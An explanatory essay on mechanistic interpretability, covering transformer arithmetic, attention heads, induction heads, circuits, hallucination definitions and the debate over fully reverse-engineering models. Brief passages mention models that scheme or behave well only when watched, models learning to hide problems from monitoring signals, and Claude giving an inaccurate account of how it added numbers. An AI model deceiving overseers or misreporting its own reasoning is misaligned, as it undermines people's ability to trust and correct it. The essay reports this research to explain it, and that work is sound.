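# Mechanistic interpretability: what it aims to explain, and why attention alone is not enough

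## What is known about a transformer and what is left to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing the computations inside it. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), gives the aim as translating these computations into "human-understandable algorithms". The field began with networks that recognise images and now deals mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers study what each part of a network computes and how the results combine, whereas many other methods of explaining a model estimate which parts of the input mattered for the output without examining the model's internals.

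Nearly all of these language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The transformer's best-known component, attention, moves information from one place in a text to another. It produces numbers that anyone can draw as a map over the words. How well such a map explains what the model wrote depends on what the rest of the network does.

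### From a text to its next token

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To write a paragraph, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, once for each new token.

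The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, by looking it up in a table. $d$ is 768 in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in the 32-layer model used in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever a layer adds available to later layers unless some layer cancels it. The stream is also the only route by which a component can pass its results to components in later layers, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition about standard transformers.

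Each layer then makes two additions to the stream, one from attention and one from an MLP ("multi-layer perceptron"). The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. A head is a component that copies information from some token positions to another. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as the layer receives it. The head multiplies this vector by three matrices of learned numbers, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and gets a query $q_i = x_iW_Q$, a key $k_i = x_iW_K$ and a value $v_i = x_iW_V$. For position $i$ and any position $j$ that is not later than $i$, it computes a score:

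$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when query and key point in similar directions. $d_h$ is the head dimension, the number of entries in a query or key (64 in GPT-2 small). Vaswani and colleagues give a reason for the square root. If the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, and it typically lands around 8 in size when $d_h$ is 64. They suspected that scores this large leave the next step, the softmax, with gradients too small for training to make progress. The softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one:

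$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms and $m$ runs over every position up to and including $i$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Later positions get no weight at all, because the model must not see the tokens it has to predict. The weights $a_{ij}$ that a head gives to the available positions on a particular text are its attention pattern. With them the head forms a weighted sum of the values, and a fourth learned matrix, $W_O$, converts the sum back to the width of the residual stream:

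$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

The output $o_i$ is what this one head adds at position $i$. With $H$ heads in the layer, and $o_i^{(h)}$ for the output of head number $h$, the complete update of the residual stream is

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^{(h)}, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + g(x_i' W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

where $x_i'$ is the stream after attention and $x_i''$ is what the next layer receives. The last term is the MLP layer. $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are two more learned matrices, and $g$ is a fixed function that the layer applies to each number separately (in the original transformer it simply replaced negative numbers with zero). The numbers that come out of $g$ are the layer's neurons, usually about four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Only $x_i'$, the vector at position $i$, appears in this term. An MLP layer processes what has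 already arrived at a position and cannot fetch anything from elsewhere in the text; fetching is the heads' work.

After the last layer the model takes the residual stream at the final position, $x_n$, and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. The result is one number for each token in the vocabulary, its logit, and a softmax over the logits gives the probabilities. The prediction comes from the final position because, as *Language-Switching Triggers* points out, no other position has access to the whole text. (These formulas leave out the rescaling of the vector before each layer reads it, and the signal that tells the model where in the text each token stands.)

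Every component only adds to the stream, so the final vector is a sum, and so are the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues write out this sum in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). The logit of "Mary", for example, is the contribution of the original token vector, plus one contribution from each attention head and one from each MLP layer. A researcher can therefore calculate how much any single head contributed directly to the logit of "Mary". The head may also have contributed indirectly, by changing what later components read and wrote, but its own term in the sum does not include that influence.

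### Every multiplication is known, the algorithm is not

Anyone who has the weights, meaning all the learned numbers in these matrices, can carry out this arithmetic and get exactly the model's output. But no person chose the weights. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them to raise the probability of each token that actually came next in an enormous collection of text. OpenAI, in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), wrote that its developers design the rules of training but "not the specific behaviors that emerge". Anthropic, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), says much the same of Claude, and adds that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us". Elhage and colleagues compare explaining such a model to recovering readable source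 code from a compiled program.

For the smallest possible transformer, we can explain the computation as well as carry it out. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which looks up the current token's vector and immediately unembeds it. Because this model cannot move information between positions, the best it can do is store which tokens tend to follow which. After "Barack", for example, it can raise the probability of "Obama". This description gives the model's algorithm and explains what the matrices are for, which we would not learn just by multiplying them out.

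Nobody has a sentence like that for most of what a large model does. Consider 36 + 59, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly without writing out any steps. It could have memorised the sum, or learned the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation and found two paths running side by side. One arrives at a rough size for the answer, somewhere near 92. The other works only on the last digits and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one. So the equations did not reveal the method, and asking the model produced the wrong one. (Their own account rests on a simplified substitute for the model. They treat what they read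 off it as hypotheses, to test on the model itself.)

### Three things "understanding attention" can mean

Vaswani and colleagues hoped that, as a side benefit, "self-attention could yield more interpretable models". They looked at attention patterns and found heads whose behaviour seemed related to the grammar of the sentence. But a person who claims to understand a model's attention may mean that they know the equation, have seen the pattern on some text, or know what job a head does, and these are very different amounts of knowledge.

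The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. In 99.3% of 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one.

Under the attention equation, each of the model's 144 heads spreads a total weight of one over the fourteen tokens of this prompt and adds some mixture of their values to the residual stream at "to". The same is true of a model with random weights, which would answer with gibberish, so the equation alone gives no reason to expect "Mary" rather than "John" or "umbrella".

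The attention pattern is more informative, because it is specific to this model and this text. Wang and colleagues found three heads in the late layers that strongly promote the right name. At the final position, these heads put an average weight of 0.59 on the token they should copy, here "Mary", across many sentences with the same structure. A reader who saw only that number would probably conclude that the model answers "Mary" because it is attending to "Mary".

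However, two other heads also attend to the names, and the more weight they put on a name, the more they *lower* its logit. Wang and colleagues call these Negative Name Mover Heads. An attention pattern can't distinguish them from the heads that raise the logit, because it shows where a head reads but not what it writes. A year earlier, Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that where a head attends (its QK circuit) and what it copies from there (its OV circuit) are separable. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that, because each attention weight multiplies a vector, a large weight on a short vector can matter less than a small weight on a long one.

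To learn what a head does, someone has to examine what it writes on more than one text. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name token, passed it through the head's value and output matrices as if the head were attending only to that token, and checked whether that name had one of the five highest logits. It did more than 95% of the time for the three helpful heads, against less than 20% for an average head. These heads therefore copy whichever name they attend to into the prediction, in other sentences as well as this one.

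This account explains much more than a heat map does. It still does not explain why the heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John", which depends on what earlier components wrote into the stream at "to". It also leaves out the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads, but when they removed all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. A description of what a head does can also be incomplete. In the same study, heads already known for continuing repeated sequences also helped to signal that "John" had occurred twice.

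### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) that stands for a recognisable concept or property. The dot product of the activation vector with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers usually name a feature by reading many passages on which it is active, and the name can turn out too narrow. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active on tables of astronomical observations and on journal citations, where the volume number and the journal's founding date together determine the last digit of the year. Individual neurons often don't correspond to single features because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more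 features than they have neurons by overlapping them, and researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. The concept of a feature is less settled than its definition suggests, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own notion of it "fuzzy".

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, introduced circuits as meaningful algorithms found in a network's weights. Researchers have since drawn them at different scales. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John sentences consists of 26 attention heads. Lindsey and colleagues use features as the parts instead. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".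 Their diagrams take the attention patterns as given rather than explaining them, so they can be as incomplete as an attention map without features. They can miss a circuit that depends on where a head attends, as Lindsey and colleagues report for a prompt asking for the opposite of "small".

An intervention changes an internal activation to see how the output changes. It is the main protection against explanations that merely sound right, because a feature can be active, or a head can attend to the right word, without affecting the output. The simplest intervention removes a component by setting its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, since zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual one, so they replaced the output with its average over similar sentences with other names. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*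 (2025) uses averages in the same way to strip a model down to the parts a task needs. An intervention can also replace one representation with another. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to produce its answer. A null result is harder to interpret because other components may compensate. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the name, other heads copied it instead.

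### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination, broadly, is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the text it was given. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating hallucination from factual error. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input, whether or not the output is true. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date, but it is not hallucinating. If a user supplies a document saying that the 2024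 games took place on Mars and asks where they took place *according to the document*, the answer "Paris" is factually correct but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. The choice of definition also affects results. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), comparing a method's scores across the existing benchmarks partly means comparing definitions.

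The most important distinction for explaining a hallucination by its mechanism is between errors of recalled fact and errors that contradict a supplied document. The error about Kalai's birthday is a failed recall, since the prompt does not contain the date and a correct answer would have had to come from the weights. In the Olympics example, the prompt contained the answer the user wanted, but the model gave a different one. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a similar case, in which the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the actual year. Some errors fit neither category well. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the prompt contained all the information needed and there was no document to misread.

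Models can be good at avoiding one kind of error and bad at avoiding the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models from that year on factual questions without outside help and on long answers that had to stay within a given document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on the factual questions and 36.2% on the document task, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%. These figures are accuracies, not hallucination rates, since declining to answer also lowers the score. They do not show that different mechanisms cause the two kinds of error, but they make it risky to assume that an explanation of one applies to the other.

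A model may get a fact wrong because it never stored the fact or because it failed to retrieve it. To distinguish these cases, Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it in a context like the one where it would have appeared in training. By that test, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but could not directly recall 26–34% of them when asked in other ways. Letting the models reason at length before answering cut the failures to 11–12%. The test uses only the models' written output, so it does not show where a fact is stored or at which step retrieval fails.

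The two kinds of error also differ in what attention patterns can show. When a model contradicts a document, the right answer is somewhere in the text, so one can at least check whether any head attended to it. In the birthday case, every head attends only to the words of the question, which do not include the date.

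## The aim of reverse engineering the whole network

Some researchers want to recover everything a network has learned to do, in a form people can read. They expect this to explain particular errors too, such as a wrong birthday. The aim is older than chatbots and began with networks that classify photographs.

### Features, circuits and universality

In 2020 most interpretability research looked for a simple account of a whole network's behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI proposed to study individual neurons and weights instead, for thousands of hours if necessary. They compared this to the microscope, which let biologists study cells for the first time. Following Theodor Schwann, who summed up cell theory in three claims in 1839, they presented their own ideas as three claims. One of Schwann's, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, and they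 warned that their own claims might be false too.

They claimed that features are the basic units of a network and that people can understand them. One of their main examples was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seemed to detect curves, each at its own angle. They generated images to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, and got curves. They looked up the photographs that activated it most and found curves at the expected angle. When they rotated those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. Finally, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original. A mistaken account of the mechanism would probably not have produced a working copy.

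They also claimed that the weights between features form circuits, which people can read. One InceptionV1 neuron detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The next layer, however, has no neuron just for cars. It spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, which was the essay's example of superposition. Olah and colleagues considered this a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, there are effectively 25 connections to disentangle. (Later work has also raised doubts about how well some of the essay's cleaner examples hold up.)

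Their remaining claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had found curve detectors in four image classifiers, but they called this evidence anecdotal. If universality holds, researchers can build a catalogue of features, something like a periodic table, and reuse it on each new model. If it mostly fails, they have to pick a few important models and, in the essay's words, "hope they stop changing every year".

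### Why read the weights at all

Testing what a network does is much easier than taking it apart, but tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. GPT-2 small could receive more than $10^{65}$ different texts of fourteen tokens, the length of the prompt about Mary and John. Yet about 124 million learned numbers determine what the model does on all of them.

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, argues for reverse engineering by comparing a neural network to a compiled program. A programmer can understand such a program without running it on every input, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all of them. In Olah's comparison, the weights correspond to the program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to its memory. Olah once favoured considering only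 realistic inputs, but there are too many of those to examine individually as well. For example, almost any object can enter a photograph from any side.

The comparison also suggests that the hard part is working out what the variables represent. The instruction `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are. Compiled programs usually lack variable names, so a reverse engineer has to work out which stretches of memory hold a single quantity and what that quantity is. In a network, a weight specifies how strongly one activation affects another, and we can't interpret it until we know what both activations stand for. This is why Olah thinks finding understandable features is arguably the central task of the field. Olah also expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and warns against hoping for a short explanation.

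In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out an important difference between neural networks and software. Programmers write source code and then compile it, whereas training turns an objective directly into weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". So someone who reverse engineers a network, unlike someone who reverse engineers software, has to hope that a readable version is possible.

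Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form holds that people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of a system like this, given good explanations and enough time. The weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if a network relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect its computation but cannot be explained to a human. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, but they think the field depends on it, and that a convincing case against even the weak form should make researchers reconsider what they work on.

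### One prompt, one capability or the whole model

In a sense, one can always explain a single output completely by writing down every multiplication the model performed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that this input gives this output. But it is nearly useless, because it gives no idea what the model would have done if one word had been different.

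A useful explanation of one output identifies the intermediate steps and lets us predict what happens if we change them. The explanation of the Dallas circuit met this standard when substituting in the California features made the model answer "Sacramento". But that result doesn't guarantee that the model uses the same steps for other cities, or when the question is worded differently.

An explanation of a capability has to hold across prompts, including ones nobody has tried, and it should predict mistakes as well as successes. If Claude 3.5 Haiku always adds two-digit numbers by its two paths, an error in the rough path on 36 + 59 should produce an answer like 85 or 105, with the last digit still correct. An equally good explanation of how a model recalls birthdays would predict which people it will hallucinate a date for.

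Explaining the whole model would also support claims about what it will *not* do, for example that no prompt will get it to help with building a weapon. Testing can only disprove such a claim. Olah and colleagues hoped in *Zoom In* that researchers could eventually break statements about a whole model into statements about circuits. Circuits are small enough to check, because anyone who understands one should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights. But, as they acknowledged, each statement about a circuit covers very little of what the model does.

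Even for people who want to understand the entire network, an explanation can only be complete enough for some purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". A rough account is enough for steering a model's tone, but guaranteeing its safety requires a very precise one. A maximally precise account would include a lot of noise that nobody wants explained.

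### What the field's definitions require

Definitions of mechanistic interpretability differ widely in how complete an explanation they require. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals, such as learning about the nature of intelligence and gaining greater assurance about how AI systems will behave. On this definition, a partial explanation can succeed if it is good enough for the goal. The paper covers reverse engineering, which starts from the parts of the network and tries to work out what they do, as well as research that starts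 from a concept and looks for the parts that represent it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude concept-based research of that kind from mechanistic interpretability, though they don't consider it worthless. They require an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

*Model-level* means that the explanation concerns the network itself, not the larger system that a user deals with. Explaining a chatbot's answer by the reasoning it wrote out beforehand is not model-level, because that text is an output of the whole system. The systems people use may run a model many times, give it tools or combine it with other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an explanation of the network alone may not explain what such a system does.

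*Ontic* means that the things in the explanation are real. The appendix to the longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. The causes are in the right order, but the explanation isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. This test is harder to apply to a network because nobody can check directly whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network could hardly predict as well as it does unless its internal structure corresponded to something in the world, and that, for the same reason, an explanation that predicts the activations at every layer is probably close to the truth. Their argument gives some support to an explanation that has passed such tests, but none to a feature that merely has a plausible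 name.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation runs from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" mentions only real things but leaves out the steps between the atoms and the weight. Correlation is not enough either, since shark attacks predict ice cream sales without causing them. "The metal rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a law but omits the mechanism, which is that the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously when heated, increasing the average distance between them. An attention map has the same flaw as the tungsten explanation, because its weights are real but it leaves out most of the steps from the text to the answer.

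An explanation is *falsifiable* if some observation could show it to be wrong. "These three heads copy the name they attend to" is falsifiable, because an experimenter can feed the heads other names and check whether they copy those too. "The model answered 'Mary' because its training made 'Mary' the best answer" is not, because one could say the same of "John" if the model had answered "John".

For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the overall goal is explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the model's activations layer by layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs. For example, the explanation that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

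They are similarly strict about the word "representation". For some activations to represent Texas, they must carry information about Texas, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to cause errors by inserting the activations where they don't belong. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations, can show only that the information is there. Testing the other two requirements takes interventions like the swap of Texas for California.

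In practice, researchers use the word much more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace it to Olah, who coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. They find that the word can now refer to research on causal mechanisms inside a network, any research on a network's internals, interpretability research in general, or whatever a particular community of researchers produces, many of whom came to the subject through concern about AI risk. The community's boundaries have been hard to justify on technical grounds. For example, in an influential guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching, a kind of intervention, as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique.

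Some researchers have proposed a stricter definition, on which an explanation must cover the complete path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most of the field's early work, including its best-known finding about language models, induction heads. These are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Given "ABABA", they find an earlier "A" and attend to what came after it, which helps the model predict "B". This covers only part of the path, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern of two tokens, or how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting "B". Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand for a chain without gaps seems to have much the same consequence if taken literally. So the label "mechanistic" is weak evidence that a paper tests a cause, and even weaker evidence that it explains a behaviour from beginning to end.

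### An MRI for AI models

Dario Amodei (2025) makes the practical case for this difficult work in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which has made this research central to the company. He argues that many of the risks of AI come from our inability to see why models do what they do. A model's behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it tends to deceive people, because a deceptive model might behave well when somebody is watching. Developers can add filters against dangerous requests, but they can discover the ways around those filters only by trial and error. Lenders can't use opaque models for some mortgage decisions, because the law requires them to explain those decisions.

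Amodei's goal is the equivalent of a very precise MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Developers would scan a model for flaws such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses in its safeguards, retrain it, and scan it again, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. This combines two goals, explaining the whole model and detecting its problems, and the second is much easier. A doctor can find a tumour without understanding how the brain works, and a scan could likewise detect most of a model's problems while leaving most of its computation unexplained. Anthropic's target for 2027 is the easier goal, that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei would "bet strongly" on a true MRI for AI within five to ten years of the essay, but worries that extremely powerful systems will arrive sooner.

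When Amodei wrote the essay, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If Claude 3 Sonnet has a billion, Anthropic had found about 3% of them. Researchers had traced only a few circuits, by hand, out of what Amodei expected to be millions. As evidence of practical value, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging for diagnosis, but it has little bearing on whether anyone can explain a whole network.

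### Gao's case for full understanding

By late 2025 some researchers had given up on explaining whole networks, at least for now. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems more directly connected with safety. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

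Gao's main argument is that understanding a model makes it easier to tell apart explanations that fit the same behaviour. A model that is scheming, i.e. behaving well only to hide other aims, may look just like one that is honestly behaving well. Gao compares studying such a model from the outside to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message gives the programmer a little information, and together they can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer look at the program's state directly, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

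Gao also wants knowledge that will still be useful when today's models are obsolete. Developers who change a model's training until a bad behaviour stops, without knowing why it stopped, can't tell when it will come back. Knowing why gives them a better chance of noticing when a new model no longer meets the conditions the fix depended on. I find this plausible only if something like universality holds, since lessons from one network carry over to the next only to the extent that the two work in similar ways.

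Gao admits that "full understanding" has no watertight definition but thinks that researchers can still measure progress toward it. To test an explanation of a feature, they can use the explanation to predict when the feature will be active, then put the predicted activations into the model in place of the real ones. To test an explanation of a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If the model performs worse in either test, the explanation has left out something that matters.

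Every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao sees this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve. But a test on which everything scores zero can't show which of two methods is better, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and gradually make them harder. Gao acknowledges that this can discourage researchers from adopting stricter tests, since they may do a lot of extra work for a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones.

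As evidence of progress, Gao compares the 2022 circuit for the Mary and John sentences with circuits from OpenAI's later work on sparse models. The older circuit's heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a somewhat harder test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text, not just over sentences of the same type.

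The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI trained the newer models from scratch to be easier to interpret, whereas GPT-2 small is an ordinary model. Gao concedes this but guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models, perhaps one narrow behaviour at a time. Gao doesn't expect the method itself to scale to the largest models, but hopes to reach a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and to learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

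One commenter on the post thought the goal was unattainable in principle because models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Giving the person unlimited time to answer a single question doesn't help much, because a fully reliable answer requires ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change it. The commenter had once been more hopeful about settling for good but imperfect arguments, but negative heads, and heads that take over when others are disabled, had made that look hard in practice too. The commenter also wondered what would still separate ambitious researchers from pragmatic ones if the ambitious ones settled for imperfect arguments.

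Another commenter answered that developers who understand the cause of a problem may be able to correct it. If they have only a warning signal and train the model until the signal disappears, the model may learn to hide the problem instead. Gao accepts that full understanding "might not even be possible" but defends the attempt because the benefit would be very large if it succeeded.

A mathematician in the same discussion raised a possibility between success and failure. Researchers might be able to divide all the relevant inputs into small regions and find a correct explanation for each, even though no single explanation holds for all of them. Every answer the model gave would then have an explanation, but there would be no source code to recover.

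## The case for explaining behaviour through attention heads

Even if no one can explain a whole network soon, researchers have good reason to start with attention heads, which are the only components that move information between token positions. If a user supplies a document saying the 2024 Olympics were held on Mars, the word "Mars" can influence the answer only if a head, or a chain of heads, carries information about it to the final position. Any explanation of how a model uses its context must therefore include attention heads.

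Heads are also convenient to study. A researcher can read attention patterns directly, without training a second network to decode them, and some hallucination detectors use them this way. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, compared with 36,864 neurons. Some heads have a function that can be described in one sentence, such as copying a name. Many heads have several functions, and researchers dispute how much attention weights explain about a model's output, but the field's best-known early results on language models, from 2021 and 2022, are about heads. Most of those results come from models that were small even at the time.

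### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head has four learned matrices, but they work in pairs. If we substitute the definitions of the query, key and value into the attention equations, $W_Q$ appears only in a product with $W_K$, and $W_V$ only in a product with $W_O$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,(W_Q W_K^{\top})\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\; x_j\,(W_V W_O)$$

Elhage and colleagues built their 2021 account of transformers on these two products. (They write vectors as columns, so in their notation the products are $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and $W_O W_V$.) The first, the core of the head's QK circuit, takes the residual stream at two positions and gives the score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$. The second, the core of the OV circuit, takes the stream at position $j$ and gives the vector the head would add if it put all its attention weight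 there. Because the two products share no matrices, two heads can attend to the same word but have opposite effects, like the heads that raise and lower the logit of "Mary".

Elhage and colleagues studied what these circuits can do alone, using transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. GPT-3, which was current at the time, has 96 layers, each with an MLP. In a one-layer model, a researcher can extend both products to the tokens. If $W_E$ is the table of token vectors, then $W_E W_Q W_K^{\top} W_E^{\top}$ lists how strongly every token in the vocabulary attends to every other, and $W_E W_V W_O W_U$ lists how attending to each token changes the logit of each possible next token.

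These tables explain some odd mistakes. Suppose that one head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", which helps the model complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". What the head writes depends only on the word it attends to, so it raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay" in each case. This also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in one-layer models.

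With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues think that no "algorithmic mystery" remains in a one-layer model, but that it contains far too much for a person to hold in mind.

### An induction head, step by step

In a two-layer model, the output of a first-layer head can enter a second-layer head's query, key or value. Elhage and colleagues call these cases Q-, K- and V-composition. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on K-composition in the models they studied.

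In the text A B C D A, each letter stands for a token. The sequence has started to repeat, so the model should predict B.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at position 2 now contains the information that this token is B and that the token before it was A.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query at position 5 from the current token, A.
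3. The induction head computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at position 2 means "preceded by A", so it matches the query. If this match scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, the softmax gives position 2 a weight of 0.97.
4. The head's OV circuit copies the token at position 2, raising the logit of B.

If A has not occurred before, no key matches, so the head attends to the first token of the text and has little effect. The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it should work even on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the right places.

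A one-layer model can't use this procedure, because the key at position 2 has to contain information about A and there is no earlier head to put it there. The induction head's attention pattern can also be misleading, even though it correctly shows that the head attends to B just before the model predicts B. The head attends there because of the token *before* B, and its pattern doesn't show the earlier head that supplied this information.

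A different mechanism can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-2 seems to use one in which an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position, and the induction head then attends one place further along. More than one head can also attend to the previous token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found one head that does this most clearly, but many others also give the previous token substantial weight.

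### How much induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by comparing predictions of the 500th token with those of the 50th. They classed a head as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raised that token's logit. They followed 34 models through training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times.

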